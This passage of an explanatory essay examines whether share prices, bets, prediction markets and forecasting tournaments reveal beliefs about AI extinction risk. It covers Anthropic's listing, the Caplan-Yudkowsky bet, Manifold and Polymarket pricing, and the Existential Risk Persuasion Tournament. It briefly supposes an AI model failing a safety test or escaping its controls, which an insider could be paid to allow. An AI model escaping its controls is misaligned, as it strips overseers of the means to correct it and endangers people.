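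So would many buyers who believed it. Hubinger's figure of 10% in a decade comes to about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. An investor who accepts it has a reason to save slightly less, like the couple facing nuclear war, but no reason to swap Anthropic's shares for government bonds, which extinction would also make worthless. Someone who expects extinction within two years would have a much stronger reason to spend, and such people probably did not buy many shares. But few of Anthropic's researchers have claimed anything so extreme.

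Amodei's own finances are consistent with this. He was worth $22.7 billion after the first day of trading, up from just over $14 billion before the listing (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He could see a 10% to 25% chance of doom and still keep such a fortune in the company, because selling the shares would not make him any safer. He may also have other reasons to hold them, including influence over the company and a pledge to give most of them away.

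Sales by employees would be just as hard to interpret. Unlike the engineers who worried about Challenger's seals, Anthropic's staff had shares and a market to sell them in. FutureSearch reports that employees other than the founders could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, though the law still forbade them to trade on undisclosed facts. An employee might sell because they expect the world to end and want to enjoy the money first, or because they want to buy a house.

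The second view therefore explains the price better, because it holds whatever buyers believed. It does not show that they took the warning seriously, and many probably never estimated the risk. Asking buyers what they believed would be more informative than studying the share price. They did accept the survivable risks, either because they thought those risks were small or because they expected the profits to make up for them.

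Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on the day of the listing. Some people who believed the warning may have refused to buy shares on moral grounds, because their money would have helped fund what they feared. If reports of the demand were roughly accurate, these refusals would have had little effect on the price, because other investors were waiting to buy the same shares.

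## Bets and prediction markets on human extinction

A contract that pays on human extinction could not show how likely its buyers thought extinction was, because nobody could collect. Anthropic's share price could not show this either. The simplest solution is to pay the pessimist first. In the method described by Econlib (2012), a person who expects the end of the world takes $1 now from someone who disagrees, and returns it with slightly more than normal interest if the world still exists on an agreed date.

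### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which appear in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. (He would also win if somebody in control of an AI deliberately used it to end the world, though he could hardly collect.)

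The odds that make such a bet worthwhile follow from a short calculation. Let *X* be the payment now, *R* the repayment, *T* the number of years between them and *q* the chance that the world ends first. Let *i* be the real interest rate at which the pessimist would trade money now for money later in a world that was sure to survive. The money received is then worth X(1+i)^T on the settlement date, and the average repayment is (1 − q)R. The pessimist breaks even when these are equal, which gives

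q = 1 − X(1+i)^T / R

Here *X* is $100, *R* is $200 and *T* is about 13 years.

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At an interest rate of 2%, the bet is good for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 35%. But an observer who does not know his interest rate cannot work out from the bet how likely he thinks doom is.

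The availability of bank loans makes the bet even harder to interpret, because nobody has to repay a bank after extinction either. Doubling $100 in 13 years amounts to real interest of 5.5% a year. Someone who can borrow at 4% would therefore do better to borrow from a bank, whether they think the chance of doom is 1% or 90%, because they would repay less if humanity survives. *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same comparison for a ten-year bet at the same odds, equivalent to a loan at 7.18%. Accepting the bet is evidence of pessimism only if no cheaper loan is available.

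Caplan's side of the bet reveals even less. He calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without lending it to Yudkowsky. If the world ends, he loses the $100 whether he lent it to him or bought a government bond.

### Will the pessimist repay?

A pessimist has good reason to spend the money at once, so there may be none left to repay the lender if the world survives. Collateral would protect the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet, which is to give the pessimist money to spend before the expected extinction. If Yudkowsky had locked up $200 to receive $100, he would have had $100 less to spend. A house would be better collateral, because the pessimist could keep living in it.

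*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet in which a donor to animal charities gave €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn promised to pay the donor €20,000 plus inflation if Colbourn or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The donor could have earned about 5% a year on shares, so he needed only a 60% chance of being repaid for the bet to be worthwhile. Colbourn had been told that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, and the donor relied instead on what he knew of Colbourn.

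For Colbourn, this was like borrowing at 21% a year above inflation. He could already borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, and at that rate he would have owed about €14,200 by the end of 2027. But the rate might rise, and he could lose the collateral if prices fell. Banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular. He put the chance of never having to repay at about half, which made the bet roughly fair at a zero interest rate. He said his main motive, though, was to show how seriously he took the danger, and he also thought the donation might help to prevent it.

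He later made a smaller bet with Caplan, described in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Caplan says nobody else had tried to make the same bet since 2017, and that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But even someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 20% has an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. The pseudonymous *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes a similar point and considers heavy borrowing unwise even for people who expect AI to arrive soon.

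With stakes of $100 or $250, both sides probably value the publicity more than the money. A few such bets also don't make a market, since each price is what two people happened to agree on.

### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, proposed rewarding the pessimist with a chance of survival. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Its residents would include forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Organizers would auction tradable tickets for the amateur places years in advance, each valid for a particular period. A ticket for a dangerous month would be valuable because its owner could sell it before the disaster or use it to enter the shelter.

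Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is just as spartan but offers little protection. The ratio of the refuge ticket's price to the resort ticket's price measures the danger.

Suppose a month at the resort is worth $1,000, and people would pay $1 million for a place in the refuge if they knew a disaster was coming. With a 0.1% chance of disaster, a refuge ticket is worth $2,000, or two resort tickets. With a 1% chance, it is worth $11,000, or eleven resort tickets. But it would also be worth eleven resort tickets if the chance were 0.1% and people would pay $10 million for a place. The ratio of ticket prices therefore gives the probability only if one knows how much people would pay for a place in the refuge if a disaster were coming.

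Comparisons between policies avoid some of this difficulty. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if a government starts a given programme, such as geoengineering, and others that are valid only if it does not. Suppose a refuge ticket costs 1.5 resort tickets with the programme and 2 without it. People then pay half as much extra for protection with the programme, so traders expect half as much danger if it starts, provided that a place is worth the same to them either way. This does not show that the programme reduces the danger, since governments may be more likely to start it in safer times.

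Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, and accepted that somebody would have to subsidize the scheme. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox notes that refuge tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters help, people have time to reach them and the staff still honour tickets. They might work for a pandemic. An AI system capable of killing everyone outside could probably also find the shelter, so a person who feared only that would pay nothing extra for a ticket.

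### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that such schemes have a deeper flaw, because a rational bettor on an existential risk makes money only if the disaster happens. People who overestimate the danger lose money steadily, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, and perhaps not even then. This is a problem even if the market survives and pays out.

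Suppose half the money in a market belongs to traders who correctly put the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, and half to traders who put it at 0.1%. If they all bet to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, the price will be the average of their beliefs weighted by their money, or 0.55%. There is a 61% chance that fifty years pass without a disaster. In that case, the traders who were right would have lost money to the others, and the price would have fallen to about 0.45%, further from the correct 1%.

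A disaster that the market survived would quickly correct the price. If it happened in the first year, the payouts would leave the worried traders with 91% of the money and raise the price to about 0.9%. After an extinction, there would be no payouts and no later price to correct.

Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or biotechnology accidents. These events happen repeatedly and people survive them, so both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they were wrong.

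Someone still has to work out the ratio of hits to near misses. For meteors, it follows from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a meteor that comes closer than the Moon has roughly a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting the Earth, or slightly more because of gravity. For accidents in biotechnology or AI, nobody knows the ratio, which juries would also need under Weil's plan for punitive damages.

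### From a survivable disaster to a fatal one

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that usually pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 5 cents suggests a 5% chance. Traders can bet on survivable AI disasters in the ordinary way, and some people hope to use these proxy contracts to estimate the chance of a fatal one. Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money called mana, has several:

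| Event | Price |
|---|---|
| AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | 5% |
| Rogue AI causes at least 1 million deaths by 2035 | 10% |
| AI gets the blame for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | 73% |

All three figures come from Manifold. The first is from *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. The second adds the figures for two dates in *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, and the third is the price in *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*. Each market had fewer than ten traders and a volume of less than 1,000 mana, so the figures are the opinions of a handful of people. The markets also use different definitions. The "rogue" contract excludes disasters whose risks the operators knew about and ignored.

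Scrooge McDuck wants to fit a curve to the prices of contracts like these and extend it to extinction. Wars, plagues and financial crises become rarer as they get larger in a fairly regular way, called a power law. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people, and that every thousandfold increase in deaths makes a disaster a tenth as likely. The chance that AI kills at least a billion people is then 1%, and the chance that it kills all eight billion is about 0.5%.

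Yudkowsky rejects the curve, saying of the contract about 5% of humans that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The contract can pay only in a case he considers narrow and unlikely, in which AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold still settles its bets. If he is right, the contract's price could stay low even if extinction were likely. Scrooge McDuck answers that Yudkowsky's side has only thought experiments to justify abandoning the usual pattern. But that pattern comes from disasters without an intelligent adversary, so it is weak evidence too.

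Forecasters disagree about this step almost as much. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cites Metaculus forecasts of whether an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. The typical answer was 50%, but the reported range ran from 15% to 87.5%. Even a perfectly accurate price for the survivable disaster would leave the fatal risk uncertain by a factor of about six.

Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the world economy but does not know whether for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky can win $5,000 if world output becomes extreme by the end of 2044. Both could be alive to settle the bet, but a quadrupling of output would be little evidence about the chance of doom. Fox suggests betting on how people will bet in future, when they are closer to the event and know more. A related method,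 reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of another skilled group.

### What Manifold's extinction prices mean

Manifold also has contracts on extinction itself. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Markets* listed a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, with 1,105 traders and a volume of 7.3 million mana. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed a 14% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, with 814 traders.

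These contracts attracted far more traders than the proxies, but traders have hardly any reason to correct the prices. Someone sure that humanity would survive to 2030 could bet against extinction by paying 95 mana to receive 100 three and a half years later, a return of 1.5% a year. The equivalent bet on the 2100 contract returns 0.2% a year. Someone sure of extinction could not collect after it happened, and could profit only by selling beforehand to a trader willing to pay more. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", which seems right.

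The prices have also been inconsistent. The creator of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* noted that it was priced lower than the contract on AI wiping out humanity by the same date, although extinction from any cause cannot be less likely than extinction from AI. The creator thought the incentives that make prediction markets accurate on other subjects work against accuracy on extinction.

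### Why prices near zero are unreliable

Long waits remain a problem in markets that use real money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a survivable disaster happens before a set date, and the chance of that is 1%. To sell the contract at 5 cents, a trader has to deposit the other 95 cents of the possible payout. If the exchange pays no interest on the deposit and a bank pays 4%, the trader needs a price high enough to make up for the lost interest.

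| Time until settlement | Most that an informed buyer would pay | Least that an informed seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 1 year | 1.0 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 5 years | 0.8 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 20 years | 0.5 cents | 54.8 cents |

Traders who know the true chance do better by leaving their money in the bank when the price is between these two, unless they expect to sell their contracts early. A five-year contract can cost 15 cents when the chance is 1%, and nobody can earn more than bank interest by waiting for it to settle. The gap between the two prices would narrow if the market paid interest on traders' deposits.

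Fees and minimum prices add to the distortion. Kalshi, the first prediction market with a US federal licence, lets people trade only at whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event costs at least ten times what it is worth. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged traders who accepted someone else's offer 7% of P(1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. A person who bought 100 contracts at 1 cent each paid a 7-cent fee on $1, or 7%, compared with 3.5% for contracts at 50 cents. By contrast, *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) shows that a fee on winnings usually lowers the price of an unlikely event below its true probability, because buyers will pay less for a smaller prize.

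Actual results suggest that cheap contracts are usually overpriced. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Prices were fairly accurate overall, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. For a 5-cent contract, a loss of that size means the event happened about two times in a hundred, instead of the five implied by the price. Gamblers call this the favourite–longshot bias, because bettors on horses also overpay for outsiders.

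All those prices came from the last ten days before a contract closed, when having money locked up hardly matters. Bürgi and colleagues attribute the bias to disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances. They also cite research on an older exchange, InTrade, where prices were distorted long before the closing date but not shortly before it, as one would expect if the wait for payment caused the distortion.

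Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found a less consistent pattern in 588 million trades on Polymarket, an exchange that uses cryptocurrency. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. The loss is 6 cents if every contract counts equally, and it becomes a gain of 4 cents if related contracts are first grouped by event. Buyers of cheap contracts lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but gained in sports. An observer therefore has no standard correction to apply to the price of a contract on a catastrophe.

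These studies also provide little evidence about chances much smaller than 1%. Suppose an exchange correctly prices a thousand unrelated contracts at 0.1% each. On average one will pay, but there is a 37% chance that none will. That result would also be likely if the true chances were ten times smaller.

### Polymarket's nuclear contract

In March 2026 Polymarket offered a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated by 31 March, 30 June or the end of the year. No such contract existed during the Cuban missile crisis. The company published a post advertising a 22% chance of a detonation in 2026, then deleted it and removed the contract after a public outcry, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026).

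The Block counted at least $650,000 in trades on Polymarket's contract on a nuclear detonation in 2026. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* says that almost $1 million was traded, and that the company archived the page instead of closing it, so no record remained on the site. Earlier versions of the contract attracted over $1.7 million for 2025 and almost $700,000 for 2023, according to HODL FM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market*.

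Having to lock up money cannot explain a price of 22%, because someone who put the chance at 1% could have bet against a detonation at 78 cents and expected to earn about 27% in ten months. Traders may have been that worried during the war with Iran, or too few sceptics may have seen the contract before Polymarket removed it. If a nuclear test counted as a detonation, the price would also be a poorer guide to the chance of nuclear war.

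Kalshi's chief executive says regulated American prediction markets are not allowed to offer contracts on war. Kalshi did offer a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. When he died, it applied a rule against paying out on deaths and settled the contracts at the last traded price. Traders who had foreseen his death therefore did not receive the full dollar per contract. Contracts on catastrophes may need similar rules to be acceptable, and such rules reduce the reward for predicting a catastrophe correctly.

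### Bets on secret military plans

Prediction markets have been much better at attracting people who know about military operations. Defector's *Prediction Markets Are Betting On A Grim Future* reports that a new Polymarket account bet about $30,000 on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The account placed its last bet five hours before American forces reached Caracas, and won over $400,000. The Block reports that several new accounts made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before they began.

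Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, looked for this pattern across Polymarket. The group searched for bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less and found 566 suspicious accounts, many of them new. The 152 that bet on military events won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million. Traders without inside knowledge should have won at most about 35% of such bets. The true gap may be smaller if the researchers noticed some accounts because they had won. But police in more than one country have made arrests, so at least part of the pattern probably reflects inside knowledge.

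The best evidence in favour of prediction markets on catastrophes is that people will trade on what they know if they expect to be paid, as they did with the lithium shares that Alchian studied. These markets also pay far more than shares do. An engineer who foresaw the loss of Challenger could have made about 12% by selling Thiokol's shares short. A contract on the loss of the shuttle, bought at 1 cent, would have returned a hundred times the stake.

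Other traders notice these bets. After one suspicious account bet on American action in Iran hours before the bombing, two others copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Such copying helps move the price towards the truth, but the people with most to gain from a few hours' warning are the forces about to come under attack. One expert said it would be naive to think that foreign intelligence agencies were not watching. Insiders can thus endanger soldiers for private profit, while the public learns of an operation only slightly earlier than it otherwise would.

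A large reward for predicting a disaster also gives people a reason to cause one. One commenter on Fox's article expected that somebody would soon do something horrible to win a bet. Another replied that criminals could already bet against an oil company and blow up its pipeline, yet there was no sign of terrorists funding themselves this way. That is somewhat reassuring, but a contract on one specific event would pay a saboteur much more per dollar than a bet against an oil company's shares.

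The military traders also knew the plan for an attack that somebody had already decided to launch. Nobody has comparable knowledge about extinction, including people at AI companies, although some employees may know that a model failed a safety test or escaped from its controls. A contract on whether a developer will report such an incident this year could pay them for revealing it, but it could also pay them to let the incident happen.

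### Who would pay for the information?

*Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) divides traders into savers, gamblers and professionals. Savers avoid prediction markets because one trader's gain is another's loss, whereas shares and bonds tend to grow in value. Gamblers want quick results. In March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a minor tennis match then in progress. Professionals need savers or gamblers to trade against, and they don't bother to correct a price if doing so earns them only a few dollars.

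The article wrongly predicted that prediction markets would not grow much. They now handle billions of dollars a month, but the article was largely right about which subjects would attract money. The head of FutureSearch, writing in Asterisk (2026), found that about 90% of Kalshi's volume came from sports, and that over 80% of Polymarket's came from sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. He still counted 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with a total volume of $3.8 billion. In June 2025, when American bombers were already on their way to Iran, such markets gave a 58% chance of American strikes there that week, while many experts dismissed the idea.

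The markets did worse on less exciting dangers. Kalshi's weekly contracts on covid attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a stated level by late December 2021, and cases did exceed it. In his view, these markets are useful for following a danger that is already in the news, but not for discovering a new one, because a story has to be big before enough people will bet on it.

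A subsidy could attract traders to neglected risks, for example by funding someone to trade with them at a loss. Funding the subsidy is difficult because everyone can read the market price for free. If a better estimate of the chance of a pandemic were worth $1 to each of ten million people, it would be worth $10 million in total, but each of them would prefer that somebody else paid. A government could pay on everyone's behalf, as it does for weather forecasts. In a market on extinction, though, the subsidy would mostly reward people for betting that the world will survive, since only they can collect.

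Works in Progress doubts that subsidies are good value even for ordinary risks, because the sponsor has to attract a whole crowd of traders. A single team of skilled forecasters may cost less and can also explain its reasons.

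## Forecasting tournaments on existential risk

Skilled forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction without anyone having to collect a bet afterwards. The largest attempt to do this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organizers, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, wanted subject experts and good forecasters to pool their knowledge by arguing instead of trading.

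### Who took part

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the next two years or less. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the Forecasting Research Institute, warns that the experts were not a representative sample, because the organizers found some of them through groups that work on existential risk. A passage from the tournament report, quoted in the discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, says that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

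In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked for at least three hours' work a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they worked in teams, where they argued, revised their forecasts and wrote a joint summary of the case for the team's median answer, the case for higher and lower answers, and their remaining disagreements. They could earn bonuses for accuracy on short-term questions and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the years after 2030, the organizers rewarded them for predicting other participants' answers.

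### The estimates

The organizers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median answers, with the AI and nuclear rows counting only experts in those fields:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
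| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, which is too low to be a price on Kalshi, where contracts cost at least one cent. A tournament can record such small numbers, but it is doubtful whether people can tell them apart. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected the wording to matter less to tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on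 what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Estimates also depend on who makes them. In the same summer, Metaculus users put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Its author, Scott Alexander, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results he lowered it to between 20% and 25%, still far above both groups' estimates.

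### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group in the tournament materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for persuasion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is more tempting when nobody will find out for decades who was right. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

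Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, partly blamed the format. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype. He wanted to focus on a few basic disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous, but the organizers encouraged people to spread their efforts over dozens of questions. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

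A better format does not seem to have narrowed the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger thought the two groups largely understood each other's arguments by the end. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The gap between the groups had started at about 25 percentage points, and they expected even the most informative event to narrow it by only about one point.

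Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

Hayek's argument depends on people knowing different things. Months of exchanging facts did not narrow the participants' disagreement, so they seem to have disagreed mainly because they drew different conclusions from much the same facts. A market would have combined their views into one price, but that price would have depended on how much money each side had, and would have hidden how far apart they were.

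### How reciprocal scoring works

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two independent teams.
2. Ask everyone the same question.
3. Find the median answer of each team.
4. Pay each forecaster according to how close they came to the other team's median.

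Suppose forecasters are asked how likely a pandemic is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the five members of the other team answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 20%. Their median is 3%. A forecaster who said 4% missed it by one percentage point, and one who said 10% missed it by seven. If the penalty is the square of the error, the second forecaster's penalty is 49 times as large. Both can be paid the same day, without waiting until 2100.

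The method works if forecasters expect each other to research the question carefully and get close to the truth. Each then does best by researching it too, because a careful stranger will most likely give the answer that careful research suggests. But if they all expect each other to answer zero without thinking, answering zero scores just as well. Karger and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, one forecaster who is known to do the research can prevent this, because the others must then do it too to match that person's answer.

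Knowledge that only one person has is harder to reward. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. But if each of the 50 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning a company secret, there would be a 95% chance that none of them knew it.

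Suppose an engineer knows that a system failed a safety test and therefore puts the chance of an accident at 30%, but expects the other team to say 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, the engineer earns most by answering 2% and not mentioning the test. In a prediction market, the same engineer could profit by buying contracts at 2 cents, which would push the price up. Reciprocal scoring thus discourages people from using the private, local knowledge that Hayek thought prices were best at gathering.

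It also doesn't penalize mistakes that everybody makes. Choosing forecasters with good records reduces this problem only if their skill extends to the question at hand. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out plans for such tournaments in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They call measures of this kind a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily until they have proved useful, for example by predicting real outcomes.

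In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the typical expert and the typical superforecaster would say. Participants earned money for predicting other people's answers, so they could state an unusual belief of their own without losing money. However, the estimates for 2100 in the table therefore depend mainly on participants' honesty.

### Testing it on questions with answers

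Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten quantities that anyone could look up at the end of the month, including covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. In the first group the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters, in the second to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third to people chosen at random.

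The table shows the typical error in each group. Zero is the average of the lottery group, and lower numbers are better. (The lottery group's own medians are below zero because a few terrible forecasts pulled up its average.)

| How people won prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| By lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

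On the main measure, the middle estimate, the difference between reciprocal and ordinary scoring was tiny and could easily be chance (p = 0.40). People also gave values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. When Karger and colleagues included these, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (p = 0.03). The groups rewarded under either scoring method clearly beat the lottery group on both measures.

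This is good evidence that trying to match skilled forecasters makes people take a question seriously. It is weaker evidence that matching them leads to accurate forecasts about extinction. Superforecasters can predict the temperature or the oil price a few weeks ahead fairly well, so anyone who matches them on those questions will also be roughly right, but nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are about 2100.

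In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers were also less worried. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that was only five experts. These estimates may not mean that the true risk is lower than either group's headline figure. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

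### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
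| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded this mistake. A forecaster who privately gave the Olympiad result a 40% chance, but expected superforecasters to say about 2%, would have scored best by also saying 2%.

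Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts were further off on both, so their better results on AI may come partly from a general expectation that technology advances quickly, and not only from knowledge of AI.

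Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the pooled forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

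### Does short-term accuracy say whom to believe?

The institute had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose views on extinction deserved more trust. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test was weak because it had just 38 questions, only some of which concerned AI, and most participants were about equally skilled. Still, the results give no reason to dismiss either group as bad forecasters.

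The results on AI alone look better for the experts. They had given the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, against the superforecasters' 2.3%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI progress should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. But faster progress explains only part of their disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants how likely extinction from AI by 2100 would be if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1%, up from 0.225% in the tournament, where the question did not include that assumption. The AI experts who replied gave 6%, up from 2%. A typical superforecaster who accepted having been wrong about the speed of AI would therefore still put the risk at a sixth of the typical expert's estimate. The institute asked a few participants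 again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most had not changed their minds.

The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that outcome will not show which group was right, because the probabilities they gave it, 99.62% for superforecasters and 97% for experts, are far too close.

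### What an informed outsider can do

A person with decisive knowledge can move a market by trading, but can hardly move a tournament's median forecast. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is the median of 88 answers. If one of them had learned something alarming and gone from 0.3% to 90%, the median would barely have changed, because it depends only on how many answers are on each side of it. This also prevents a wealthy person with unfounded views from distorting the result, as could happen in a small market. But an informed participant could only try to persuade the others, which rarely worked in 2022, and people who were not invited could not do even that.

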